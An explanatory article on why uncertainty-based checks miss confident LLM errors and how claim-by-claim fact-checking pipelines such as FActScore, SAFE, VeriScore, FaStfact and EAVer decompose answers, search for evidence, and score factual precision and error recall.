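# Checking AI answers claim by claim against search results, and how many confident errors this catches

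## What is a confident error, and why look outside the model for it?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent answers that sometimes contain false statements, which researchers usually call hallucinations. Several kinds of software try to catch these after the model answers. One kind splits the answer into claims (statements that evidence could show to be true or false), looks each claim up on Wikipedia or the open web, and flags or rewrites what the evidence does not support. This takes searches and further model calls for every answer. Another kind uses fewer resources and consults no outside source. It estimates how uncertain the model is and treats uncertain answers as suspect.

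A confident error is a wrong answer that the model gives with high certainty and repeats when asked again. Some papers call it a stable or self-consistent error. Checking answers without searches is cheaper and catches many errors, but it fails on confident errors, which are the main reason to pay for searches.

### Measuring uncertainty by asking again

A language model chooses its next word partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on different runs. Sampling methods ask the model the question several times and flag the answer if the responses disagree. SelfCheckGPT, a tool from 2023, does this and treats variation between the responses as a sign of hallucination, according to *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026).

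Wording is a poor guide to disagreement, because a model can phrase one answer in ten ways. Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) presented in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measures disagreement in meaning. A second model sorts the sampled answers into clusters, putting two answers together when each implies the other. In the simpler, count-based version, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, each cluster *k* then gets a share *p*ₖ, the fraction of samples that fall into it, and the score is the entropy of those shares:

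H = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Suppose a user asks for the birthplace of a little-known Dutch botanist, and the town register gives Zwolle. In ten samples, the model answers Leiden four times, Utrecht three times, Delft twice and Zwolle once. The entropy is about 1.28, on a scale from 0 (one meaning) to 2.30 (ten different meanings). A checker with a threshold of 0.5 flags the answer.

If all ten samples give Leiden, there is one cluster with a share of 1. The entropy is zero, since ln 1 = 0, and the checker flags nothing. Lowering the threshold does not help, because entropy cannot go below zero and a correct answer given ten times out of ten also has zero entropy. Farquhar and colleagues aimed their method only at a subset of hallucinations, arbitrary wrong answers that change from run to run.

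Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well detection methods catch wrong answers that a model gives consistently. They used trivia and science questions, and counted a wrong answer as self-consistent only if fifteen further samples all meant the same as the model's top-choice answer. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one (0.5 is chance). Across four models, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores are almost guaranteed by the selection, because semantic entropy measures disagreement between samples and the selected errors have none, while some right answers vary a little. Methods that do not measure disagreement also scored lower on self-consistent errors, which is more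 telling. The best of these was a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Its AUROC fell from 0.86–0.96 to 0.75–0.86, even when it was tested on the same question set it had trained on.

Larger models made fewer of the varying errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly across nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. So as models improve, confident errors may make up a larger share of the remaining errors. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) adds that step-by-step reasoning makes errors more consistent. It also cites Ding (2026), who found that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48 per cent of the time even where agreement between its samples exceeded 0.8.

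Another definition uses the model's certainty instead of repetition. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) calls an error a delusion when the model's confidence in it exceeds the average confidence it assigns to correct answers. The paper found delusions across different models and model sizes. Models instructed to decline questions they did not know the answer to were less likely to do so for delusions than for ordinary errors.

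### Three origins

Tan and colleagues left the causes open. Other work points to at least three, and they differ in what would put the error right.

If a model's training texts repeat a misconception, or state something that has since changed, the model will reproduce the error as consistently as it reproduces a fact. Wang, Wei and colleagues note that hallucinations occur at low uncertainty for this reason, and that the usual remedy is to edit the model's stored knowledge or train it further. They mention this as background and do not measure how common these hallucinations are.

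A model with no stored answer can also make the same guess every time. This may be what happens with the botanist, if her surname is common in Leiden. To create this situation, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as birth city and employer. A person's surname determined each attribute with an adjustable probability ρ; otherwise the attribute was random. The researchers trained small models on half of these people and held back the rest for testing. Some detection methods worked well when ρ was zero, but most of them failed when it was 0.9. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well as ρ rose, at every size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters.

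The same team then tested larger models, including GPT-5, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Nobody can set ρ here, so they substituted the overlap between the Wikipedia articles that mention the things named in the question and those that mention the things named in the model's answer. The greater the overlap, the more the model's ten samples agreed. On the two open models where the team could run a full range of detectors, most detectors did barely better than chance in the group of questions with the greatest overlap. Overlap is a rough proxy, though, because it can also be high when the model has good reason to answer consistently.

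The strangest case is a confident wrong answer to a question that the model can answer correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for it in three steps:

1. They asked each question six times, once with the model's top choice and five times with some randomness, and kept the questions that the model got right every time.
2. They asked again with a different lead-in. One lead-in imitated a child asking for help with a school project. The other described two students, Alice and Bob, sitting a hard test, and included a few spelling mistakes.
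3. Where the model now gave a wrong answer, they measured its certainty by the probability of the first word of the answer, by the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and by semantic entropy.

The cut-off for calling an answer certain was the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones, which works against finding confident errors. Even so, between 10 and 40 per cent of the wrong answers lay above it. The models were open ones of 7 to 27 billion parameters. Versions trained to follow instructions did worse. About a fifth of the plain Mistral model's errors had a certainty of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of its instruction-tuned version's errors had a certainty of 0.9 or more. Methods that withhold an answer when certainty is low let a notable share of these errors through, and the one based on sampling let through the most.

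*HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), answers much of the objection that the Alice and Bob story invites mistakes. It uses plainer prompts, some of which simply ask for accuracy. Told to be truthful and meticulously accurate, Llama 3.1 changed its correct answer about Greenland's national animal from polar bear to Arctic fox. Across all prompt types, the three models tested gave wrong answers to 3 to 14 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly six times out of six. Under the realistic prompts, 9 to 43 per cent of such errors came with high certainty. Multiplying the two rates for Mistral suggests that it makes confident errors on roughly 0.5 to 4 per cent of the questions it can answer, depending on the question set and the measure of certainty, which is a small share but enough to matter in a long text.

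*HACK* also tests whether "can answer" is a meaningful category. The team shifted the models' internal activations in a direction associated with true answers, which adds no information. This corrected 13 to 21 per cent of the errors on questions the model had passed, compared with 5 to 7 per cent on questions it had failed six times out of six. The difference supports the distinction, although most errors of both kinds remained.

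If a model can answer correctly, rewording the question may be enough, with no need for a search. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tried this on two models of 8 and 12 billion parameters. When the instructions asked for an answer only, at least one rewording or change of settings produced the right answer for 62 per cent of the questions that the model had got wrong. For 36 per cent none did. But one lucky hit was enough to count, and the typical rescued question came out right in only 13 to 17 per cent of its paraphrases. A user who rewords once will therefore gain much less than the 62 per cent suggests. Once the instructions also allowed "I don't know", the share that stayed wrong without any admission of doubt fell from 36 to 4 per cent. (Kim and colleagues call these persistent errors confabulations, which reverses the sense that Farquhar and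 colleagues give the word.)

### Agreement when the model has documents

Many systems now search a collection of documents before answering and give the model the passages they find, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation. Even with retrieval, agreement between a model's answers is not a safe sign that they are correct. Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, ran such a system with GPT-4o-mini on six sets of questions, sampling five answers to each question, and defined a silent error as a wrong answer for which all five samples mean the same thing. Under dense retrieval, which picks the passages whose numerical representations are closest to the question's, 59 per cent of 280 wrong answers were silent, so a method that looks only at disagreement could reveal at most 41 per cent of the errors. For a second system, which also searched a graph of linked entities,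 the maximum was 58 per cent.

Confident errors often come from the search. If every sample starts from the same misleading passages, drawing more samples repeats the mistake. In Julka's example, the question is which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, a monument at Abydos in Egypt. The reference answer is Seti I, but the search led to Ramesses II, whose temple is next to Seti's, and all five samples named Ramesses II.

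The results behind the pooled figure vary widely, from 9 per cent on a clinical set with only 11 errors to 84 per cent on a set of yes, no or maybe questions, where samples agree easily. Without that last set, the pooled figure falls only to about 57 per cent. Drawing more samples helps a little. On one set, 79 per cent of the errors were silent with five samples and 68 per cent with twenty. These results all come from one small model released in 2024, so the exact ceiling should not be assumed to hold for current systems. Julka also warns that ambiguous questions or plain overconfidence can produce the same pattern as a bad search.

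### What an outside source adds

The evidence in an outside source does not depend on how confident the model is. The town register lists Zwolle whether the model answers Leiden once or ten times, and comparing the two is no harder when the model keeps giving the same answer. In the Osireion case, a small example of this, the samples agreed perfectly but the retrieved passages contradicted them.

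There is some direct evidence that outside knowledge helps correct persistent errors. Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The methods that used external knowledge corrected about 20 per cent of the persistent errors they flagged, while the others corrected almost none.

A second language model is also, in a sense, an outside source. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which one Qwen model made self-consistent errors, and Tan and colleagues improved detection by adding a probe on another model's activations. The 9.6 per cent figure comes from one pair of models, and a misconception common in all models' training data would presumably affect both.

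An outside source can expose a confident error only if it contains the correct fact and doesn't repeat the error. It may lack the fact for an obscure entity, meaning a person, place or thing about which little has been written. It may also repeat the error, even though it doesn't depend on the model's certainty, because models learn from Wikipedia and the web, where checkers also search.

The other condition is that the checker reads the evidence correctly. The checker is usually a model too, here called the judge, and it can misread the passages it is given. Julka's evidence check used a model to decide whether each passage supports or contradicts the answer. According to the paper, checks on the evidence and on the search still flag most silent errors. But in a clinical stress test with the backup searches switched off, the evidence score reached an AUROC of 0.72 overall and only 0.56 on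 questions for which the search returned anything. Much of the apparent success came from the default score that the check assigns when the search returns nothing.

### Counting what a checker catches

Every claim is either true or false, and the checker either flags it or lets it pass. Take an invented case of 100 claims, 20 of them false:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 15 | 5 | 20 |
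| True claims | 8 | 72 | 80 |

Error recall is the share of false claims that the checker flags, here 15 of 20, or 75 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that it flags, here 8 of 80, or 10 per cent. Either number means little alone, because a checker that flags everything has perfect error recall. Julka's strictest rule comes close to flagging everything, since it accepts an answer only when the checks on the samples, the evidence and the search all rate it low-risk. It accepts only 7.7 per cent of answers, and 91.9 per cent of those are right, compared with 69.7 per cent of all answers. If every withheld answer counts as flagged, the rule's error recall is about 98 per cent and its false-alarm rate is about 90 per cent.

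Error recall also depends on which errors are in the sample. If the five false claims missed in the table were all confident errors, and the 15 caught were all ones on which the model wavered, the checker would have 75 per cent recall but add nothing to sampling the model repeatedly. Recall on confident errors alone would show whether the checker adds anything, but few evaluations report it.

Error recall, which measures the checker, is easy to confuse with factual recall, which measures how many of the relevant facts the answer includes. Factual precision is the share of the answer's claims that the knowledge source (the collection searched for evidence) supports. A biography of the botanist with just one correct sentence has perfect factual precision and very low factual recall. A checker's error recall on that text is undefined because there are no false claims to catch.

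## How does a pipeline check an answer, step by step?

A claim checker usually works as a pipeline, a fixed series of steps in which a language model or a search engine does one job and passes its output on. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about Marit Solvang, and it writes:

> Marit Solvang was a Norwegian glaciologist, born in Bergen in 1921. She led the first survey of the Gråtind glacier in 1958 and later taught at the University of Oslo. Her teaching inspired everyone who met her.

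Solvang and her survey are invented, but suppose that reliable sources date the survey to 1953 and support everything else in the first two sentences. The pipeline then has to identify the date as the only error in those sentences.

### From answer to verdict

The first step is decomposition, which splits the answer into atomic claims, short statements meant to carry one piece of information each. A model reads the answer one sentence at a time and returns a list:

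1. Marit Solvang was Norwegian.
2. Marit Solvang was a glaciologist.
3. Marit Solvang was born in Bergen.
4. Marit Solvang was born in 1921.
5. She led the first survey of the Gråtind glacier.
6. The survey took place in 1958.
7. She taught at the University of Oslo.
8. Her teaching inspired everyone who met her.

Claim 6 does not say which survey it means, so nobody could look it up. The next step, decontextualisation, rewrites each claim so that a reader can understand it without the surrounding text. Claim 6 becomes "The first survey of the Gråtind glacier, led by Marit Solvang, took place in 1958." Some pipelines also drop claims that no evidence could settle, and claim 8 is an obvious candidate.

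A model then writes a search query for each claim. For claim 6 it might write "Marit Solvang first survey Gråtind glacier year". Leaving out 1958 is sensible, since a search for the wrong year may favour pages that happen to contain it. The search returns passages from the knowledge source:

- "In the summer of 1953, Solvang and four students made the first survey of the Gråtind glacier."
- "The first aerial photographs of the Gråtind glacier date from 1958."

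The judge reads the claim and both passages. It should answer "not supported" because the first passage gives a different year, although it could mistake the 1958 in the second passage for support. Given suitable passages, it marks claims 1 to 5 and claim 7 as supported. If claim 8 is still on the list, the judge marks it as not supported, because no passage could establish what everyone felt.

Finally, the pipeline computes a score, usually factual precision. The score is 6 of 8, or 75 per cent, if the pipeline keeps claim 8, and 6 of 7, or 86 per cent, if it drops that claim. A user who wants to know what is wrong with the answer needs the individual verdicts more than the score. But researchers built most of these systems to compare language models, and for that purpose the score is the main output.

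None of these steps depends on how confident the chatbot was, although some recent systems give up part of this independence to save money.

### Checking against one Wikipedia article

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that most later pipelines follow. It measures how much of a model-written biography is right. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit for this, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40 per cent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces.

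FActScore splits the biography into sentences and sends each one to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, to be broken into claims. For each claim, it picks five passages from the subject's Wikipedia article, each at most 256 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). A judge model receives the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?". If the judge's word probabilities are available, FActScore compares those for "True" and "False"; otherwise it looks for either word in the reply. An optional second check hides each token of the claim in turn and estimates from Wikipedia text how likely that token is. If this check is used, a claim counts as supported only if it passes both.

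The team also tried turning claims into questions and comparing answers, which worked less well. To check that Samuel Oboh is an architect, the model generated a question about his job and got the answer "Vice President". The claim failed the check because the two job titles did not match, even though both were true.

FActScore has no decontextualisation step, and in its narrow setting it mostly does not need one. It searches only the subject's Wikipedia article, so "she" nearly always means the subject. However, the program must know in advance which article to open, and it can miss facts that Wikipedia records elsewhere. For instance, Zamfir Arbore's work for the newspaper *Românul* appears in the newspaper's article but not in his own. An answer about several people or events has no single article to check against.

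The score for one answer *y* is its factual precision. If *A*(*y*) is the list of atomic claims in the answer and *C* is the knowledge source, then

*f*(*y*) = (1 / |*A*(*y*)|) × Σ 𝟙[*C* supports *a*]

where the sum runs over every claim *a* in the list, and 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The score for a model *M* is the average over the prompts *x* that it answers:

FActScore(*M*) = E[*f*(*M*(*x*)) | *M* responds to *x*]

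The average excludes refusals, so a model can raise its score by declining difficult questions. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims per answer alongside the score.

They state three assumptions behind the definition:

1. Whether the knowledge source supports a claim is beyond debate.
2. Every claim is equally important.
3. Pieces of information in the knowledge source do not conflict or overlap.

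They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come reasonably close to meeting them. In their data, two human annotators labelling the same claims agreed 91 per cent of the time. About 70 per cent of the disagreements came from claims whose support was open to debate, such as whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia article calls him one, but he commercialised the metal detector rather than inventing it. Wikipedia also sometimes contradicts itself. The article on Tim Fischer, a former Australian ambassador to the Holy See, gave his starting year as 2009 in the text and 2008 in a table, so a checker could reasonably reach either verdict on that date.

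The second assumption, that every claim counts equally, is the most artificial. One sentence about Ylona Garcia's television appearances became eight claims, and the claim that *ASAP* is a TV show counts as much as the claim that she appeared in it. Solvang's wrong survey date lowers the answer's score as much as a wrong nationality would.

### A different tool for each kind of claim

*FACTOOL* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) searches the whole web instead of a single article, and uses other tools for claims that a web search cannot settle well. For ordinary factual answers, one ChatGPT call extracts claims of no more than 15 words and replaces unclear pronouns. A model then writes two queries per claim, and Google returns snippets, the short extracts under each search result. The judge reasons step by step before it labels the claim true or false. When it finds an error, it also explains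 the mistake and tries to correct it.

In a mathematical solution, each calculation is a claim. The model turns it into a line of Python code that returns "True" or "False", so the judge has nothing to interpret. In a literature review, each claim is a citation with a title, year and authors. FacTool looks up the title on Google Scholar, requires the title and year to match exactly except for capitalization, and has a model check whether the cited authors are among the real ones.

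These checks are strict but narrow. Chern and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys 5,364,765 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60 per cent of the price. ChatGPT multiplied the full number of glasses by $5. This was the wrong calculation because it ignored the discount, but FacTool passed it because the multiplication was correct. The citation check shows that a paper exists and who wrote it, but not whether it is relevant.

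FacTool tests computer code by running it, but has no outside source of correct outputs to compare the results with. Instead, the model writes three test inputs and three solutions of its own, and FacTool treats the majority output for each input as correct. Like other forms of repeated sampling, this can miss confident errors, because the model may make the same mistake in most of its solutions. On one test problem, every generated solution failed on the same simple case, converting zero to binary in a required format.

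### Several searches for each claim

A single query can miss evidence that exists. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches several times before it decides. *LongFact*, the question set released with it, covers 38 topics, so the program cannot rely on one known article. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) lists what happens to each atomic claim:

1. A model rewrites the claim so that it stands alone.
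2. A model checks whether the claim is relevant to the question.
3. A model writes a search query.
4. Google runs the query.
5. A model decides whether the results support the claim.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat, usually five times. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) explains that each new query is based on the earlier queries and their results. For Solvang's survey, the first search might find only a general page on the glacier, and the second could then be for the expedition's date. The drawback is that the searches for a claim have to run one after another.

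*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) notes that SAFE reuses FActScore's instructions for splitting an answer into claims, except for a short description of the task. It also reports that the relevance check sometimes removes claims that a search could have tested. If a removed claim is false, it never reaches the judge, so better searches can't help catch it.

Using Google may matter less than the rest of the procedure. *FactAlign* (2024) re-ran SAFE with a Wikipedia search instead of Google to save money. The two versions' counts of supported claims correlated at 0.93, and their counts of unsupported claims, which matter more for catching errors, correlated at 0.82. Because these correlations compare only counts, the two versions could agree on how many claims fail but disagree about which ones.

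SAFE's other contribution is a score that takes account of how much an answer says. Factual precision alone rewards brevity, so SAFE combines it with a measure of factual recall. If *S* claims are supported and *N* are not, then

*P* = *S* / (*S* + *N*)

*R*ₖ = min(*S* / *K*, 1)

F1@K = 2*PR*ₖ / (*P* + *R*ₖ)

and the score is zero when *S* is zero. *K* is the number of supported claims at which an answer counts as complete. Without claim 8, the Solvang biography has six supported claims and one unsupported one, so *P* is 0.86. With *K* set to 10, recall is 0.6 and F1@K is 0.71. With *K* at 6 the score is 0.92, and with *K* at 100, the value that *FactAlign* used, it is 0.11. All three describe the same text with the same wrong date.

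Song and colleagues set *K* separately for each kind of task, as the median number of claims that their pipeline extracted from the answers. Wan and colleagues object that this is circular, because the pipeline under examination supplies its own standard of completeness. They add that an answer loses nothing by running far past *K* with trivial or repeated facts. Their alternative replaces *K* with *K*′, the number of claims that human annotators think a checker should extract from that particular answer:

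*R*ₖ′ = 2 / (1 + exp(γ|*S* − *K*′|))

The constant γ sets how steep the penalty is. Recall is 1 when *S* equals *K*′ and falls when *S* is higher or lower. The formula needs a human count for every answer, so it suits comparisons on a prepared test set but cannot score a new answer. An error also counts twice. Solvang's biography has seven claims worth extracting and six are supported, so the wrong date lowers both precision and recall.

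### Fewer and fuller claims

Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to extract only verifiable claims. Their guideline defines such a claim as a single event or state with the details of time, place and relation needed to identify it. From the Solvang biography, VeriScore might extract four claims:

- Marit Solvang was a Norwegian glaciologist.
- Marit Solvang was born in Bergen in 1921.
- Marit Solvang led the first survey of the Gråtind glacier in 1958.
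- Marit Solvang taught at the University of Oslo.

The sentence about inspiration yields no claims. Three of the four claims are supported, so precision is 75 per cent. This matches the first version only by coincidence, because that version had eight claims and counted an opinion as well as the wrong date against the answer. Scores from different pipelines are comparable only if the pipelines split text in the same way.

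VeriScore still extracts claims from one sentence at a time, but it also gives the model up to three sentences before that sentence and one after. The model can replace "she" with "Marit Solvang" as it extracts the claim, so VeriScore needs no separate rewriting step. It also skips the query-writing step and uses the claim itself as the query. This saves a model call, but the query for Solvang's survey now includes the wrong year. Google returns up to ten results, and the judge receives the title, snippet and link of each.

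Song and colleagues began with three labels. A claim is supported if the evidence backs every part of it and contradicts none, contradicted if the evidence contradicts at least one part, and inconclusive if some part lacks evidence or the results disagree about it. Human annotators labeled 176 of 320 claims supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Because so few claims were contradicted, the team merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported". A user who sees that label cannot tell whether a source gives 1953 for Solvang's survey or no source mentions it.

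Human raters preferred the claim lists from SAFE's extraction and rewriting steps to VeriScore's in only 26 of 360 judgements. They judged which list had more verifiable and less unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore aims for, so the result is only weak evidence of whether either list helps a checker find errors. VeriScore's filter does respond to the kind of text. VeriScore extracted 2.31 claims per sentence when GPT-4 continued passages from non-fiction books, and 0.03 when GPT-4 wrote stories.

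### Searching only when the model is unsure

Later systems try to avoid some of the searches. FaStfact, which Wan and colleagues presented in October 2025, gives the extracting model a chunk of several sentences, or the whole answer, instead of one sentence. The model lists the verifiable claims and, in the same call, labels each one from memory as supported, non-supported, irrelevant, likely supported, likely non-supported or unsure. A claim skips the search if it gets one of the first three labels and the model's confidence in that label is above a threshold. The confidence is

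*C* = *P*(*label* | *claim*)

the probability that the model assigns to the label it has chosen.

This makes the check depend on a model's certainty again, which using an outside source was meant to prevent. If the extracting model has learned that Solvang's survey took place in 1958, it can label the claim as supported with high confidence, and FaStfact will never search for the page that gives the date as 1953. The risk is greatest when the same model writes and checks the answer.

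When a claim does need a search, FaStfact retrieves more text than its predecessors. It fetches whole web pages, which average about 7,050 words, compared with about 24 for a search snippet. A keyword search then selects the most relevant sections for the judge. Wan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the false claim that the smartphone market grew 27 per cent annually from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore, which used snippets, found scattered growth rates for other periods and judged the evidence insufficient. FaStfact found a table of yearly sales and refuted the claim, but the reason it gave was that growth varied from year to year, which would also count against a correct average. A better reason is that the sales in the table imply average growth of about 37 per cent a year.

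FaStfact's judge gives each claim one of five verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, not enough evidence, or unverifiable. The unverifiable verdict removes opinions and vague statements that the extraction step failed to filter out. The score counts refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough evidence as non-supported, but users can still see the separate labels.

*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes selective searching further and describes two other attempts to improve on the standard design. FIRE (2025) keeps searching for evidence on a claim until it can reach a verdict. VeriFastScore (2025) collects evidence for each sentence, then uses a specially trained model to extract and judge the claims in one step.

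EAVer, which appeared in September 2026, replaces the fixed series of steps with one model that learns to manage the whole check. It groups claims about the same entity and rates its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low. If every claim in a group rates high, EAVer judges the group without searching. Otherwise it searches for evidence on the whole group and writes a short memo of what it finds, which it can reuse for later claims. On the Solvang biography, one search about the glacier could settle both who led the survey and when. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the correct verdicts, had it produce 1,447 worked examples, and trained smaller models on them, mainly the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

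EAVer reached the right verdict on 85 per cent of the claims it rated high-confidence, 67 per cent of those it rated medium and 80 per cent of those it rated low, so a high rating does not guarantee a correct verdict. The researchers suggest that medium-confidence claims had the lowest accuracy because they look familiar and lead to vague searches, whereas low-confidence claims often contain unusual names that make the right page easier to find.

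They also tested EAVer without the confidence rule. Searches rose from 4.1 to 7.7 per answer, but EAVer still accepted about 36 per cent of false claims. On average, then, the skipped searches would not have caught more errors. This offers some reassurance that the shortcut does little harm, but it may instead mean that the model accepts familiar falsehoods even after a search. The test did not examine confident errors separately, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

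### What a check costs

A pipeline's design determines how many model calls it makes. Let *N* be the number of sentences, *M* the number of claims and *q* the number of searches per claim. By Wan and colleagues' count, FActScore makes *N* + *M* calls and no web searches, because it uses a local copy of Wikipedia. SAFE makes *N* + (3 + *q*)*M* calls and *qM* searches. For the Solvang biography, with three sentences, eight claims and five searches per claim, FActScore needs 11 calls. SAFE needs 67 calls and 40 searches if every claim passes the relevance check. VeriScore, which extracts four fuller claims, needs 7 calls and 4 searches. If FaStfact processes the biography as one chunk and rates three claims as uncertain, it needs 4 calls and 3 searches.

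Two teams have measured the resources pipelines use to check longer answers. Wan and colleagues counted the tokens used by five pipelines, all running the same underlying model, on a test set of 400 answers averaging 465 words. Zheng and colleagues counted searches on two test sets, one of them adapted from Wan's.

| System | Tokens per answer (Wan and colleagues) | Searches per answer (Zheng and colleagues) |
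|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 7,893, in a version that uses Google | 35.9 |
| FacTool | 4,480 | not measured |
| SAFE | 49,622 | 106.9 |
| VeriScore | 22,848 | 19.2 |
| FIRE | not measured | 37.7 |
| VeriFastScore | not measured | 15.6 |
| FaStfact | 5,615 | not measured |
| EAVer | not measured | 3.1 |

SAFE uses the most resources on both measures, including more than 100 tokens for every word it checks. FacTool used the fewest tokens, but its scores were the furthest from those based on human annotation. The search counts exclude model calls, and EAVer's low figure excludes training. Both teams were also comparing their own system with others'.

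A pipeline that treats each claim separately often retrieves the same pages repeatedly. Eight claims about Solvang, for example, will mostly lead to the same few pages. In a separate count, Zheng and colleagues found that between 24 and 67 per cent of the links earlier pipelines retrieved for an answer had already come up for that same answer, compared with 0.3 per cent for EAVer.

*FACTS&EVIDENCE* (2025), an interactive tool that shows users each claim beside evidence from the web, takes 30 seconds to a minute for a passage of five to seven sentences. SAFE's claim processing was much slower when Song and colleagues tried it with GPT-4 in 2024, taking 35 minutes to handle 100 claims one after another. Just the fixed instructions for rewriting claims and checking their relevance cost about $1.70 per 100 claims. Human checking cost more, with Min and colleagues paying about $4 for each short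 biography.

The main designs differ in what they check and where they look:

| System | Unit checked | Knowledge source | Searches | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (2023) | Atomic claim from one sentence | The subject's Wikipedia article | One per claim, in a local copy, returning five passages | True, false |
| FacTool (2023) | Claim of up to 15 words, calculation, citation or block of code | Google snippets, Python, Google Scholar, or the model's own test solutions | Two per factual claim, one per citation | True, false |
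| SAFE (2024) | Atomic claim, rewritten to stand alone | Google results | Usually five per claim | Supported, not supported, irrelevant |
| VeriScore (2024) | Verifiable event or state with its details | Google snippets | One per claim, returning up to ten results | Supported, unsupported |
| FaStfact (2025) | Verifiable claim from a chunk or whole answer | The model's memory if confident, otherwise whole web pages | None if confident, otherwise one or more per claim | Supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, not enough evidence, unverifiable |
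| EAVer (2026) | Claims in groups about the same entity | The model's memory if confident, otherwise Google results | None if confident, otherwise usually one per group | Supported, unsupported |

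## How many false claims do these pipelines catch?

In tests from 2023, the better pipelines flagged roughly three quarters to four fifths of the false claims, but also 15 to 29 per cent of the true ones. Two later tests suggest that pipelines catch a smaller share of false claims, about 64 per cent in one test and roughly half in the other. Several of these figures are recalculated from published results, because most papers emphasise a measure that gives little information about missed errors.

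### Why a good average can hide missed errors

Most claims in a typical answer are true, so a checker that never flags anything looks accurate even though it catches no errors. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a set of 94 ChatGPT answers that annotators split into claims and labelled, includes such a checker as a baseline. This baseline gets 81 per cent of the verdicts right. Its F1 on true claims, a combined measure of precision and recall, is 0.88, higher than that of any real checker in the comparison.

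Mistakes in opposite directions can also cancel out. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are false, and a checker passes ten of them but wrongly flags ten true claims. It will report a factual precision of 80 per cent, which is correct, although its error recall is only 50 per cent.

Min and colleagues reported that FActScore came within 2 percentage points of the human score, but errors could cancel in the same way in that result. It also depends on choosing the best variant of FActScore for each model whose biographies were checked. One variant was only 0.4 points off on ChatGPT's biographies but 9.9 points off on those of PerplexityAI, a search engine that uses a language model to write its answers. The variant with ChatGPT as judge was more accurate on individual claims, but it put the factual precision of ChatGPT's biographies at 65.1 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent from human annotators.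 Most of its mistakes were marking unsupported claims as supported.

Another common measure is correlation with human judgements. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared checkers this way, using 4,467 pieces of text that two annotators had each labelled. This correlation can also be high when a checker misses many errors. If a checker caught exactly half of the errors in every answer, its error counts would correlate perfectly with the human counts.

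### Unsupported claims in biographies

In an appendix, Min and colleagues tested how well FActScore judges individual claims. They used claims that human annotators had prepared, and measured how well each judge detected the ones that Wikipedia does not support. This category includes some true claims that Wikipedia doesn't record. They reported F1, which combines two shares:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

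Here *P* is the share of flagged claims that are unsupported, and *R*, or error recall, is the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags. A judge that flags 15 of 20 unsupported claims and 8 of 80 supported ones has a *P* of 65 per cent, an *R* of 75 per cent and an F1 of about 70.

| Writer of the biographies | Flag everything | Repeated sampling, small judge | Wikipedia passages, small judge | Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT judge | Minimum recall of the ChatGPT judge |
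|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 71.4 | 66.0 | 78.7 | 87.5 | 78% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 48.4 | 61.9 | 80.2 | 67% |
| PerplexityAI | 30.9 | not tested | 51.1 | 65.8 | 49% |

All columns except the last show F1. Flagging everything scores well on InstructGPT's biographies because more than half of their claims were unsupported. The small judge is a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. For the repeated-sampling check, it compared each claim with other biographies of the same person by the model that wrote the claim, and the result was decided by majority vote. Retrieval beat repeated sampling by about 13 points on the two sets where the team could run both methods. But on ChatGPT's biographies, the small judge with retrieval scored only 3.6 points higher than flagging everything.

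The ChatGPT judge depended heavily on the retrieved passages. When it checked from memory the biographies that ChatGPT had written, it passed 90 per cent of the claims, although annotators found support for only 58 per cent. It flagged about 10 claims in every 100 when about 42 were unsupported, so it caught at most about a quarter of the unsupported claims. Its F1 was 25.4 from memory and 80.2 with the Wikipedia passages.

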